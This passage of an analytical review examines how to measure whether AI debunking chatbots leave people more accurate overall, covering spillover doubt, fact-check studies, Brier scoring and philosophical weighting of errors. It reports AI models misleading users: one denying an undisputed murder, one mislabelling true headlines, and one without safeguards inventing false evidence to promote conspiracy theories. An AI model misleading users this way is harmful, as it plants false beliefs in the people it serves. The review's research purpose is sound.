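The discernment score can also hide a loss. If credence falls by 10 points for false statements and by 5 for true ones, discernment rises by 5 points even though the person has become less confident in true statements. Studies should report the averages for true and false statements separately, as well as the difference. They also need to avoid false statements that almost everyone already rejects. Someone who rates a false statement at 5 out of 100 can't lower that rating by 10, so doubt about everything would lower their ratings of true statements more and look like a loss of discernment.

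### What happened to belief in real conspiracies

The 2024 questionnaire included three conspiracies that really happened: the CIA's MKUltra programme, one concerning the tobacco industry, and Operation Northwoods, a 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage attacks and blame them on Cuba. In the supplement, Costello and colleagues report that discernment between the true and false conspiracies was 1.46 points higher after the debunking conversation than in the control group. The confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 2.95, so the result just missed statistical significance. The interval makes a substantial loss of discernment unlikely, but any gain was small.

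We can use this figure to estimate the change in true beliefs. Belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group (the 3.05-point fall plus the control group's 1.64-point rise). If discernment rose by only about 1.5 points, belief in the real conspiracies probably fell too, by roughly 3 points. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the spillover was general doubt about conspiracies and the rest was better judgement. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different statistical models, and it rests on just three true statements.

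The researchers suggest that their format may have hidden a larger improvement. The three true conspiracies appeared in a block of mostly false ones, and people who rate a long list of similar statements tend to give similar answers to all of them. The format also can't show whether the doubt spread beyond conspiracies, because none of the true statements was an ordinary fact about history or science.

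A more direct test is to see what happens when the AI tries to talk someone out of a true belief. In the second 2024 experiment, only the 1.2% of participants who had named a real conspiracy, fewer than 20 people, provided such a test. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the interval mentioned earlier runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, so the AI could have greatly weakened or greatly strengthened their true beliefs.

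The researchers also report that the effect on true theories differed from the effect on the others by about 21 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This difference is much more precise than the estimate for true theories alone, which is odd because it should include the same uncertainty. The comparison probably used the whole sample to estimate how much ratings vary, which is risky when one group is so small.

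Waiting for participants to name true theories is a very inefficient way to study the effect on those beliefs. Assuming, for illustration, that changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 190 people in each group to estimate the effect to within 5 points. If 1.2% of participants name a true theory, that would mean recruiting about 32,000 conspiracy believers. It would be much easier to recruit people who already believe in MKUltra and give the AI its usual instruction to argue against the theory. The AI might concede that the programme existed, which would be useful to know. If it persuaded anyone that the programme did not exist, the researchers would have to correct that belief before the person left.

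An AI can also deny that an undisputed event happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly told 34 participants in the Kirk study that Kirk had not been murdered. Leaving these conversations out hardly changed the immediate effects. But the questions were about cover-ups, hidden factors and trust in the official explanation, so they did not directly measure whether anyone had started to doubt that Kirk was dead.

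### Fact-checks that lower belief in true statements

Other attempts to fight misinformation have reduced people's belief in true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw simulated social media posts containing a fact-check, tips on media literacy or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated several true and false claims.

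Almost all the interventions lowered belief in the false claims, but they generally lowered belief in the true ones too. This included new versions the researchers had designed to avoid the problem. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland, and mostly not significant in Hong Kong. Hoes and colleagues point out that people see far more true than false information in the media, so even a small rise in doubt about true claims could do a lot of harm.

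None of these interventions was a conversation with an AI. A debunking chatbot may do less harm because it gives specific reasons to doubt one theory, whereas a general warning about fake news gives people a reason to doubt everything. However, the estimate for the three real conspiracies suggests that the harm from a chatbot isn't zero.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found a different problem in an early experiment with AI fact-checks, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's fact-check of each headline. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

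Among participants who had to see these fact-checks, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's mistakes did clear harm that this average doesn't show. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

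This result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. Matthew DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that the experiment used a "now outdated" version of ChatGPT and only a single response. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, the newer GPT-4o, with web search, correctly classified 49 of 55 real and fake news items, and participants' judgements improved greatly when they discussed the items with it.

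In the newer study, the researchers removed the six items that GPT-4o had got wrong, so participants were not meant to see the kind of mistake that misled people in the headline experiment. The study therefore does not show that people have become better at spotting an AI's wrong verdict. AI fact-checks now do less harm because the AI is wrong less often, but a wrong verdict may be just as persuasive as before.

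### Choosing the true and false statements

A study of AI debunking could add a short test of beliefs that the conversation did not cover. About 20 statements would be enough to include several kinds, half of them true:

- Real and imaginary conspiracies, to show whether people have become less suspicious or better at telling the two apart.
- Ordinary claims about history and science, to show whether doubt has spread beyond conspiracies.
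- Recent news, because people who distrust old theories may still accept new rumours, or the reverse.

The true statements should be about as surprising as the false ones. If the true ones are familiar facts and the false ones are outlandish, people can score well by accepting whatever sounds normal.

Researchers also need to check that the statements they treat as false are false. One theory on the list that Costello and colleagues used in 2024 was that interest groups have at some time held back inventions that would make energy cheaper or cleaner. A single historical example would make this true, so a fall in belief in it may not be an improvement.

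Some control participants could read a short article correcting the same theory instead of having an unrelated chat. This would show whether any general doubt comes from talking to an AI or from having a belief corrected.

### Whether people learn to judge claims on their own

People might rate old conspiracy theories more accurately without getting better at judging new rumours. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* reports a test of this with 67 people in the United States and Britain, who took part in three sessions two weeks apart.

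In each session, participants first judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they started with the right one, they kept it in 99%. But this improvement did not carry over to their unaided judgements.

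| When participants judged items without help | Change in accuracy from first to last session |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session | Down 6.8 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Straight after using the AI | Down 15.3 percentage points, statistically significant |

The first row is the better measure of lasting skill, because it shows how people did two weeks after they last used the chatbot. The study found no sign of a lasting gain, but it did not establish a lasting loss, because the confidence interval ran from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The second row may partly reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the AI that wears off between sessions.

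The fall in accuracy after using the AI came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. Participants were therefore accepting more fakes as real, which a study that tested only for excessive scepticism would have missed.

The main weakness is that no group did the same tasks without an AI. People might have got worse because they were bored by the third session, or because the later items were harder. The sample was also small and selective, since 28 of the 105 recruits dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. All the judgements came from a pool of 49 news items. Spotting a fake picture is also a different skill from judging a conspiracy theory, and three sessions may be too few to learn either.

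Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards, so the way a chatbot helps may matter. But this was only a correlation, and it could be a coincidence because the researchers tested many conversational strategies. Participants' own accounts of their progress were a poor guide to how much they had improved. The researchers classed 27% of participants as having grown more confident in the AI as a teacher, even though the group as a whole showed no improvement in accuracy without the AI's help.

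### Trust in AI after good and bad conversations

Ideally, people would trust an AI more after it informed them accurately and less after it misled them. In the first experiment where Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against conspiracy theories, trust rose in both cases. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.37 points after the AI argued against a theory and by 0.52 points after it argued for one, a small but statistically significant difference. In the second experiment, trust was again slightly higher after the AI argued for a theory, but the difference fell just short of significance.

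The paper also reports a small difference in trust across all four experiments combined, but is inconsistent about which group trusted the AI more. The safer conclusion is that misleading people did not reduce their trust in the AI. Participants gave these ratings before the researchers told them about the false claims, so they had little reason to feel deceived. They had also chosen theories they found partly believable, and people may like an AI that agrees with them.

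The experiments had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the rise may come from chatting with any fluent AI. The same problem affects the 101-person supplementary sample from 2024, in which trust rose by 0.80 points after a debunking conversation.

More trust is reasonable if the AI is usually right. It becomes a problem when people apply it to claims that are wrong, including claims in later conversations on other subjects. For example, after a chatbot convinces someone that the moon landings were real, that person might accept its mistaken advice about a medicine with less checking.

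We can roughly estimate how much this matters. In the pooled data, one standard deviation more trust went with 5.4 points more movement in people's beliefs, adding together the AI's effects for and against a theory. Trust rose 0.37 points after debunking, or about 0.23 standard deviations. If trust caused the difference in movement, that rise would add about 1.2 points to the total, or 0.6 points in each direction. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found about 2 points more correction for each extra point of trust, which implies a similar increase of about 0.7 points.

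So one conversation probably makes people only slightly more likely to believe the AI's next error. The effect could grow if trust keeps rising with repeated use, and it would apply to every subject the person asks about. But trust might level off, or fall when people notice the AI making a mistake.

Researchers could measure this directly instead of relying on a general question about trust. A week after the debunking conversation, they could show participants new true and false statements on unrelated subjects, with a randomly chosen half labeled as coming from an AI. If the label raised belief in false statements more among people who had talked to the debunking AI than among controls, the earlier conversation would have made them more vulnerable to new errors. Responses to the true statements would show whether it had also made them more willing to accept accurate information.

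## Calculating the net change in accuracy

A single conversation can make someone less sure that 9/11 was an inside job, more sure that the steel in the towers reached 1,000°C, and better informed about how steel behaves in a fire. To tell whether that person has become more accurate overall, researchers have to put all three changes on the same scale.

### The Brier score

A common choice is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in a false statement scores 0.64, and a credence of 0.6 scores 0.36.

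The plain distance would be simpler, but it rewards exaggeration. Take a person who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. If they report 0.7, they can expect an average distance of 0.42 from the truth. If they claim to be certain and report 1, they can expect 0.30, so they do better by overstating their confidence. With squared distances, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30. In general, a person whose real credence is *q* and who reports *r* can expect a Brier score of

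(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on what the person reports, and the first part is smallest when *r* equals *q*, so the person always does best by reporting honestly.

The Brier score is lowest on average when people hold the right credence, which also helps in judging chatbots. Suppose a tenth of the theories people bring to a chatbot are true. Someone who can't tell which ones should give each a credence of 0.1. If we measured error by plain distance from the truth, a chatbot that pushes everyone down to 0 would have a lower average error than one that leaves them at 0.1 (0.10 against 0.18), but by the Brier score its error would be slightly higher (0.10 against 0.09).

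Squaring also gives more weight to confident errors. Raising belief in a false claim from 0.1 to 0.2 worsens the score by 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 worsens the score by 0.17.

### Adding up the changes

The net gain from a conversation is a weighted sum over the focal belief and the side claims:

Net gain = sum of *w* × (fall in Brier score with the conversation − fall in Brier score without it)

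The weight *w* is how much each statement matters, and researchers use the control group to measure how far the score falls without the conversation. Side claims usually have no rating from before the conversation, so researchers can instead subtract the score of people who had the conversation from the score of matched controls. If they test only three randomly chosen claims out of the twelve true ones a person saw, they should multiply the total for those three by four.

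Researchers have to calculate the scores person by person and then average them, because squaring the average credence gives a different answer. If two people both start at 0.8 on a false theory and both fall to 0.6, the average gain in accuracy is 0.28. If one falls to 0.4 and the other doesn't move, the average credence is still 0.6, but the average gain is only 0.24.

In the debunking experiments, squaring the average belief gives a noticeably different result from averaging the squared beliefs, because some people change their minds a lot and others hardly at all. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, average belief in the baseline conversation fell from 80.5 to 69.6, while the standard deviation grew from 15.6 to 24.6. Dividing the averages by 100 and squaring them gives a gain of 0.164. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus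 the variance, so the true gain was 0.127, which the first calculation overstates by more than a quarter.

### A worked example

The example below is only illustrative because its inputs come from different studies with different AI models. It uses the shortcut because the published averages don't include individual ratings, and it gives all weights the same value.

| Statements | Number per conversation | Average credence | Gain in accuracy |
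|---|---|---|---|
| False focal belief | 1 | 0.805 to 0.659 | 0.214 |
| False side claims | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.60 | −0.063 |
| True side claims | 12 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 1.08 |

The first row uses the second experiment in *Just the Facts*. The control group's credence fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.792, which is an accuracy gain of 0.022. Subtracting this from the first row's gain of 0.214 leaves about 0.19. If ratings were as spread out as in the first experiment, the gain before subtraction would be about 0.18.

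The number of false side claims comes from the automated check of GPT-4o's debunking. The 10-point rise in belief in those claims is an assumption. For a rough comparison, ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines by about 13 percentage points in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, but a passing detail may have less effect than a verdict.

Excluding the true side claims, the conversation improves accuracy by 0.15, or by 0.13 after subtracting the control group's change. The errors cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

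The true side claims far outweigh the other two rows. With equal weights, learning three of them counts for more than the whole improvement on the conspiracy theory, so an AI could raise its score by reciting trivia. For example, one true claim in *Just the Facts* was that Kennedy and later Oswald were taken to the same hospital. Learning this should count for less than a third of a correction about who killed Kennedy.

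The total also depends on how many statements the researchers include, so a longer questionnaire can make the same conversation look better. In the 2024 experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group, from an average of about 38. That drop adds roughly 0.03 per theory to the total, so including 14 theories would add about 0.47, more than twice the gain on the focal belief. Researchers should publish the focal gain, the loss from false claims and the gain from true claims separately, so that readers can apply other weights.

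### How bad the errors would have to be

A break-even point shows how large a loss would cancel the benefit. If *x* is the average credence in the false claims after the conversation, the loss equals the 0.214 gain when

0.57 × (*x*² − 0.50²) = 0.214

This gives *x*² = 0.625, so the break-even credence *x* is about 0.79. People would have to go from complete uncertainty about the AI's false claims to being fairly confident in them, a rise of 29 points. In the study by Jones and colleagues, one-line messages changed beliefs by 20 points and full conversations changed them by 39, so a detail that the AI mentions once would probably raise belief by less than 29 points. Subtracting the control group's change lowers the break-even credence to about 0.77.

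If uptake is 10 points, the AI would have to make about 1.9 false claims per conversation to cancel the gain. That is 15% of the 12.6 checkable claims that GPT-4o made in a typical debunking conversation.

Both break-even points depend on people starting with a strong false belief. People who are only unsure have less to gain. In the first experiment of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and participants' average belief started at 55. Debunking was a clear success by the usual measure, belief in the conspiracy theory, which fell by 12.1 points. That drop improves the Brier score by about 0.12. But the AI also made 1.52 false claims per conversation to support its case. At 10 points of uptake, those claims would worsen the score by about 0.17, so the conversation would have left people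 less accurate overall, not counting any true side claims they picked up.

That model was allowed to invent evidence, but the example shows that an effective correction can still reduce users' overall accuracy if the AI is careless and the users were not very wrong to begin with.

### People who never held the misconception

A public tool may also reach people who don't believe the theory. They see the same errors but have no misconception to correct. If a share *p* of users hold it, the average net gain per user is

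*p* × 0.214 − 0.063

The net change is zero when *p* is about 29%, or 33% after subtracting the control group's change. If only one user in ten held the misconception, the average user would lose 0.04.

The debunking experiments can't reveal this problem because they analyse only believers. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analysed 1,290 people and excluded even more, 1,828, because software judged that they had not described a conspiracy theory they believed. In the second experiment, they used a more inclusive definition and excluded 296 people for this reason, leaving 903 in the analysis after other exclusions. These figures cover belief in any conspiracy theory, and far fewer people would believe a particular one. If a health agency sent everyone an AI-written rebuttal of a single rumour, the share of recipients who believed the rumour could easily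 be below 29%.

Asking users what they believe before the correction avoids most of this. DebunkBot does this, although it can't stop a curious visitor from pretending to believe, as the DW reporter did. The 29% figure also assumes that nonbelievers absorb errors as readily as believers and gain nothing, but some of them will have mild doubts that the conversation can settle. Counting the true side claims, even at a small weight, would lower the threshold further.

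### Why general doubt is expensive

Hoes and colleagues warned that even slightly more doubt about true claims could do a lot of harm. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) quantified this risk with a simple model in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 30% of it and 60% of reliable news. Their score is the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted. It starts at 57 − 1.5 = 55.5 percentage points.

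If people stopped believing misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5. Each percentage-point rise in acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95, so ending all belief in misinformation is worth about as much as a 1.6-point rise in acceptance. In their simulations, Acerbi and colleagues found that a one-point rise was enough to match it. The difference probably arises because they drew each simulated person's acceptance rate from a bell curve cut off at zero, so an average set to zero comes out at about 8%.

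The conclusion is much the same with either figure. If a correction made people two points less willing to accept reliable news, it would lower accuracy by more than eliminating belief in misinformation would raise it. This makes the earlier estimate that belief in real conspiracies fell by about 3 points after debunking worrying, though doubt about conspiracies may not extend to ordinary news.

The result held when Acerbi and colleagues assumed that belief in misinformation reduces acceptance of reliable news, even when this effect was a hundred times stronger than the reverse. It also held when they assumed that people accept 90% of misinformation instead of 30%, although acceptance of reliable news then had to rise by about four percentage points to match the effect of eliminating misinformation.

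The model has two weaknesses for this purpose. The 5% figure comes from studies of news websites in the United States and Europe, which leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts, where many conspiracy theories spread. The model also treats every item as equally important. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a very harmful falsehood has an equally valuable true counterpart, but people may see the falsehood and never see the true one.

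About 4.5% of the claims in a debunking conversation are false, which is nearly the same proportion, so the same logic applies to warnings that make users more sceptical of the AI. In the worked example, a warning that kept users from picking up any false claims would gain 0.063. Lowering belief in each true claim by about two-thirds of a point, from 60 to 59.3, would cancel that gain.

### Choosing what to compare the conversation with

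All the figures so far compare the conversation with no correction, which is the right comparison if people would otherwise have looked nothing up. But someone curious enough to open a chatbot might have searched the web instead, and a search also corrects some errors and introduces others.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this alternative. In the main trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated 16 true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. Both methods raised belief in true statements relative to false ones by similar amounts. People using AI finished slightly faster,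 averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for people using search.

If web search does as well as a chatbot, the chatbot's net gain over search is close to zero, however large its gain over doing nothing. The trial does not show that the two are equal, though. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research improved the gap between true and false beliefs by 0.26. The estimated difference between AI and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well past that in both directions. AI could therefore have an advantage over search half as large as the effect of research, or a disadvantage a third as large.

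The trial also used a list of statements fixed in advance, so it would have missed any false detail outside that list that someone learned from a chatbot or a website. The participants were researching political topics, not defending a conspiracy theory, so a tailored argument may have been less useful to them.

The comparison is dated. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that search engines now often put an AI summary above their links, so researchers running a new trial would have to decide whether to switch these summaries off. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that led the work, adds in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that the results could change with each new model.

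An operator who could pay for professional fact-checkers should instead compare the AI's corrections with human-written articles. An article takes longer to produce and doesn't address the reader's own reasons for believing the misconception, but it may contain fewer errors. The comparison should also cover true statements, because the human fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

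The experiment also shows why researchers should assign the tools at random. Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when they chose to look, even though ChatGPT had correctly identified it as false. The verdicts probably did not cause all of this difference. People may have looked mainly when a headline already seemed plausible, so comparing users with non-users would make the tool look harmful.

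A correction's format and the timing of the test can matter as much as who wrote the correction. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, randomly assigned about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore to receive no correction, a set of links, a written explanation or a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot. The misinformation consisted of real photographs with false captions. Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot group had the largest gain in discernment, but it was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, none of the corrections had an advantage, and the chatbot group had declined relative to the control group. In India, the decline occurred even with claims the chatbot had never discussed.

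A false caption is easier to forget than a conspiracy theory someone has believed for years, so these results are compatible with the 2024 effect lasting two months. But they show that a net gain calculated on the first day may not last, so the calculation should use the delayed test whenever there is one.

Operators can use the net change in accuracy to compare two versions of an AI, and it may rank them differently than the change in the focal belief alone. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message lowered belief from 80.8 to 69.1, a gain of 0.15 after subtracting the control group's change. The full conversation gained 0.19. If the single message contained a third as many false claims as the conversation, its loss would be 0.02 instead of the conversation's 0.06, and both versions would have a net gain of about 0.13. The single message would also teach fewer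 true facts, so the choice would again depend on how much weight those facts are given.

### How uncertain the answer is

The net gain depends on three uncertain numbers: the focal gain, exposure and uptake. The focal gain is the least uncertain. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the 95% confidence interval for the fall relative to the control group was 10.4 to 16.0 points, which is within about a fifth of its midpoint.

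Exposure is less certain. People may see only 0.16 false claims per conversation if most of the automated checker's flags were false alarms, or 1.2 if newer models write longer replies without becoming more accurate. The table gives illustrative results for these values at three levels of uptake, starting from a focal gain of 0.19 and leaving out true side claims.

| False claims per conversation | Uptake of 2 points | Uptake of 10 points | Uptake of 20 points |
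|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The net gain is positive in eight of the nine cases and negative only when errors are common and people readily believe them. The number of errors hardly matters if uptake is 2 points, nor does uptake matter much if there are very few errors. Researchers can already narrow down exposure by having people recheck the software's flags. Uptake is the more important unknown because nobody has measured it for a debunker's side claims.

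Multiplying average exposure by average uptake can also understate the loss, because both are probably highest for obscure theories, where the AI is least reliable and users know least. Suppose half of users see an average of 0.24 false claims and have an uptake of 5 percentage points, while the other half see 0.90 and have an uptake of 15. Multiplying the overall averages, 0.57 and 10 points, gives a loss of 0.057, but the actual loss is 0.0735. Scoring each person separately avoids this error, provided the sample includes enough obscure theories.

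A modest study could show whether the net gain is positive for a typical conversation. With 141 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, an uptake estimate of 10 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. At 0.57 false claims per conversation, the net gain would then lie between 0.08 and 0.17. The study would also measure how much people learn from the true claims, but it could not determine how much weight to give that knowledge.

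## Deciding which errors count, and for how much

Suppose a chatbot corrects someone's misconception about the moon landings but leaves them with a wrong date for a Soviet rover. How much the wrong date should count against the correction depends on what makes a belief worth having. No experiment can show that, and philosophers' answers can lead to different verdicts on the same chatbot.

### Believing truths and avoiding errors

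In the 1890s, the philosopher William James argued that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, explains that neither aim is enough alone, because a person could achieve the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing.

The weight given to false beliefs relative to true ones can decide which chatbot is better. Suppose two chatbots correct a conspiracy theory equally well, but one gives long answers and the other gives short ones. The typical user of the first also picks up five true beliefs and one false one, while the typical user of the second picks up two true beliefs and no false ones. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −1, the first chatbot wins by 4 to 2. If a false belief scores −4, the second wins by 2 to 1. The second chatbot scores higher whenever a false belief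 counts more than three times as much as a true one.

The same weight determines how sure a person should be before believing something. If an error is *k* times as bad as a truth is good, believing a claim that has probability *p* of being true has an expected value of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 1, believing a claim is worthwhile if it is more likely to be true than false. When *k* is 9, the claim must be more than 90% likely to be true. If 96% of a debunker's claims are true and users can't tell which, they are better off believing all of them than none, unless an error is more than 24 times as bad as a truth is good.

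James thought people worried too much about error. He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this view showed only a "private horror of becoming a dupe". But he also accepted that we can wait for better evidence when nothing forces us to decide. Most side claims don't force users to decide. They can accept that astronauts walked on the Moon without forming an opinion about Soviet rovers, so even James's position gives them a reason to leave such details open.

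Researchers who measure credence can't express Clifford's caution by doubling the penalty for errors about false statements. Believing a false statement is the same as disbelieving its true denial, so the penalty would depend on how they worded the question. It would also reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Someone whose real credence is *q* would get the best expected Brier score by reporting *q*/(*q* + 2(1 − *q*)), so a person who is 50% sure would do best to report 33%. Weights should therefore depend on what a question is about, not on whether its answer is yes or no. Researchers who are especially worried about false beliefs can separately report how many people end up confident in a falsehood.

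### The problem of trivial truths

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the best-known defence of judging beliefs by their truth. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (2009) holds that believing a truth with 90% confidence is more valuable than believing it with 70% confidence. He also judges social practices, from private conversation to court procedure, by whether they lead people towards true beliefs or false ones, and the same test can be applied to using a chatbot to debunk misconceptions.

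An advantage of this standard is that researchers can check it without deciding what other people ought to care about. But some truths seem hardly worth having. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, imagines someone proposing to spend an evening memorizing the phone book for Topeka, Kansas. A person who declines would miss hundreds of true beliefs, but that doesn't seem like much of a loss.

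As the worked example showed, equal weights let an AI raise its score by reciting trivia. They can also give a good conversation a low score if the AI corrects a dangerous belief about vaccines but gets several immunologists' birthplaces wrong.

There is also no natural way to count truths. "The South Tower collapsed first" and "the North Tower collapsed second" could count as one fact or two. If they count as two, an AI can raise its score by repeating itself.

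Goldman's solution was to count only answers to questions that interest the person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, believing a true answer scores 1, withholding judgement scores 0.5 and rejecting the true answer scores 0. Organising answers by question also makes counting easier, because several sentences that answer the same question can share one weight. Researchers can count only the questions that interest the person and still use the Brier score to measure accuracy on each one.

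### Three ways to set the weights

Besides the person's interests, researchers could base the weights on an error's practical consequences or on how much else it would lead the person to misunderstand.

Suppose an AI persuades a parent that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, but makes three mistakes along the way. The parent is fascinated by the history of the scare. The weights in the table are illustrative.

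| The AI's error | Practical consequences | Explanatory importance | The parent's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second dose can wait until the teenage years. | High | Low | Low |
| The vaccine stays in the blood for life and kills the virus. | Low | High | Low |
| The 1998 paper that started the scare appeared in the *British Medical Journal*. | Low | Low | High |

Suppose one chatbot wrongly says that children should have the second dose much earlier, another makes a mistake about how the vaccine trains the immune system, and a third makes one about whether the paper appeared in *The Lancet*. Each method ranks a different mistake as the worst, so the methods would disagree about which chatbot to avoid.

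Weighting errors by their practical consequences fits the ordinary reason for caring about accuracy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that true beliefs about local geography get us to work on time, while false beliefs can mislead us in trivial and very important ways. Researchers could estimate an error's weight by multiplying the chance that someone acts on it by the harm that would follow. But they would have to weight the original misconception in the same way. Thinking that NASA faked the moon landings rarely changes what anyone does, so by this measure correcting that belief achieves little.

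Explanatory weights give more credit for correcting the theory that the moon landings were faked, because it distorts a person's picture of space travel, government and science. Researchers could estimate these weights by asking how many other questions someone who believed the error would get wrong. If the test also included those questions, it would count the same damage twice.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a related theory in 1967, in which scientists should value informative answers as well as true ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "X wins" is more informative than "X or Y wins" but less likely to be true. Levi allowed a range of balances between the two values rather than a single correct one.

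Weighting errors by the user's interest respects their reasons for starting the conversation. But a conspiracy theory can shape what interests the user. Someone who thinks 9/11 was an inside job may care a lot about the temperature of the steel, and might lose interest in it after giving up the theory. Things that matter to people, such as a vaccination schedule, can also bore them.

For health advice, practical consequences should come first, because a parent's false belief about the vaccine schedule can leave a child unprotected against measles. For a historical hoax, explanatory importance makes more sense. Researchers could follow Levi by choosing several reasonable sets of weights before they see the results, then reporting the net gain under each. If one chatbot has the highest net gain under every set, the disagreement about weights doesn't affect which chatbot ranks first.

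### Whether a gain on one belief can excuse an error about another

Any net score lets accuracy on one subject make up for an error on another. Berker thinks this kind of offsetting is a mistake when we judge what someone should believe.

Berker discusses an atheist scientist who wants a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. The scientist is too bad a liar to fake belief, but with the money would discover many truths and correct many errors. If the aim is simply to have as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible, the scientist should come to believe in God, contrary to the scientist's own reasoning. Most people would say this belief was unjustified, however much good research the grant funded.

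Berker compares this with a common objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores the "separateness of persons" by allowing us to harm one person to benefit others. Berker argues that adding up accuracy similarly ignores the separateness of propositions. Whether the scientist should believe in God depends on the reasons for and against that belief, not on what it would do for other beliefs.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, described an even stranger case in 2013. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes what she sees, each has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

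By the Brier score, Emily is more accurate overall if she holds the absurd belief that what she sees isn't there. If she trusts her eyes, the best she can do is give each of the ten children a credence of 0.5, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies what she sees, her penalty is 1 for that error and 0 for the ten children, whose behaviour she can now predict perfectly.

One reply is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, not change it into something easier to predict. On this view, we can use the Brier score to measure how well Emily's beliefs fit the facts, but we should not tell her to choose beliefs for their effects on those facts. This avoids the absurd result but gives up the simple idea that people should believe whatever would make them most accurate.

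Others defend reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014) argue in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* that only the beliefs a process produces directly should count. They apply this to another of Berker's examples, in which a dying mathematician's stubborn belief that he will recover helps him live long enough to prove important theorems. The belief is unjustified despite the later theorems, because ignoring medical evidence is a poor way to predict one's own health.

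Berker also challenges reliabilism with the example of someone who answers no whenever asked whether a number is prime. This answer is right for 75 of the first 100 whole numbers and about 92% of the first million, and the success rate approaches 100% as the numbers get larger. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that this person is justified in believing that 7 is not prime. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept this, provided the person has no evidence against that belief. They point out that we can reasonably believe our car is still where we left it just because thefts are rare. Goldman also defended reliabilism, but Berker (2015) rejects that defence in *Reply to Goldman*.

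A user who accepts everything a debunker says is in a similar position. If 96% of the debunker's claims are true, a reliabilist could say that the user is justified in believing the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C, even though it did not. The user may have done nothing wrong, but a study should still count the false belief.

### Judging a belief and judging a chatbot

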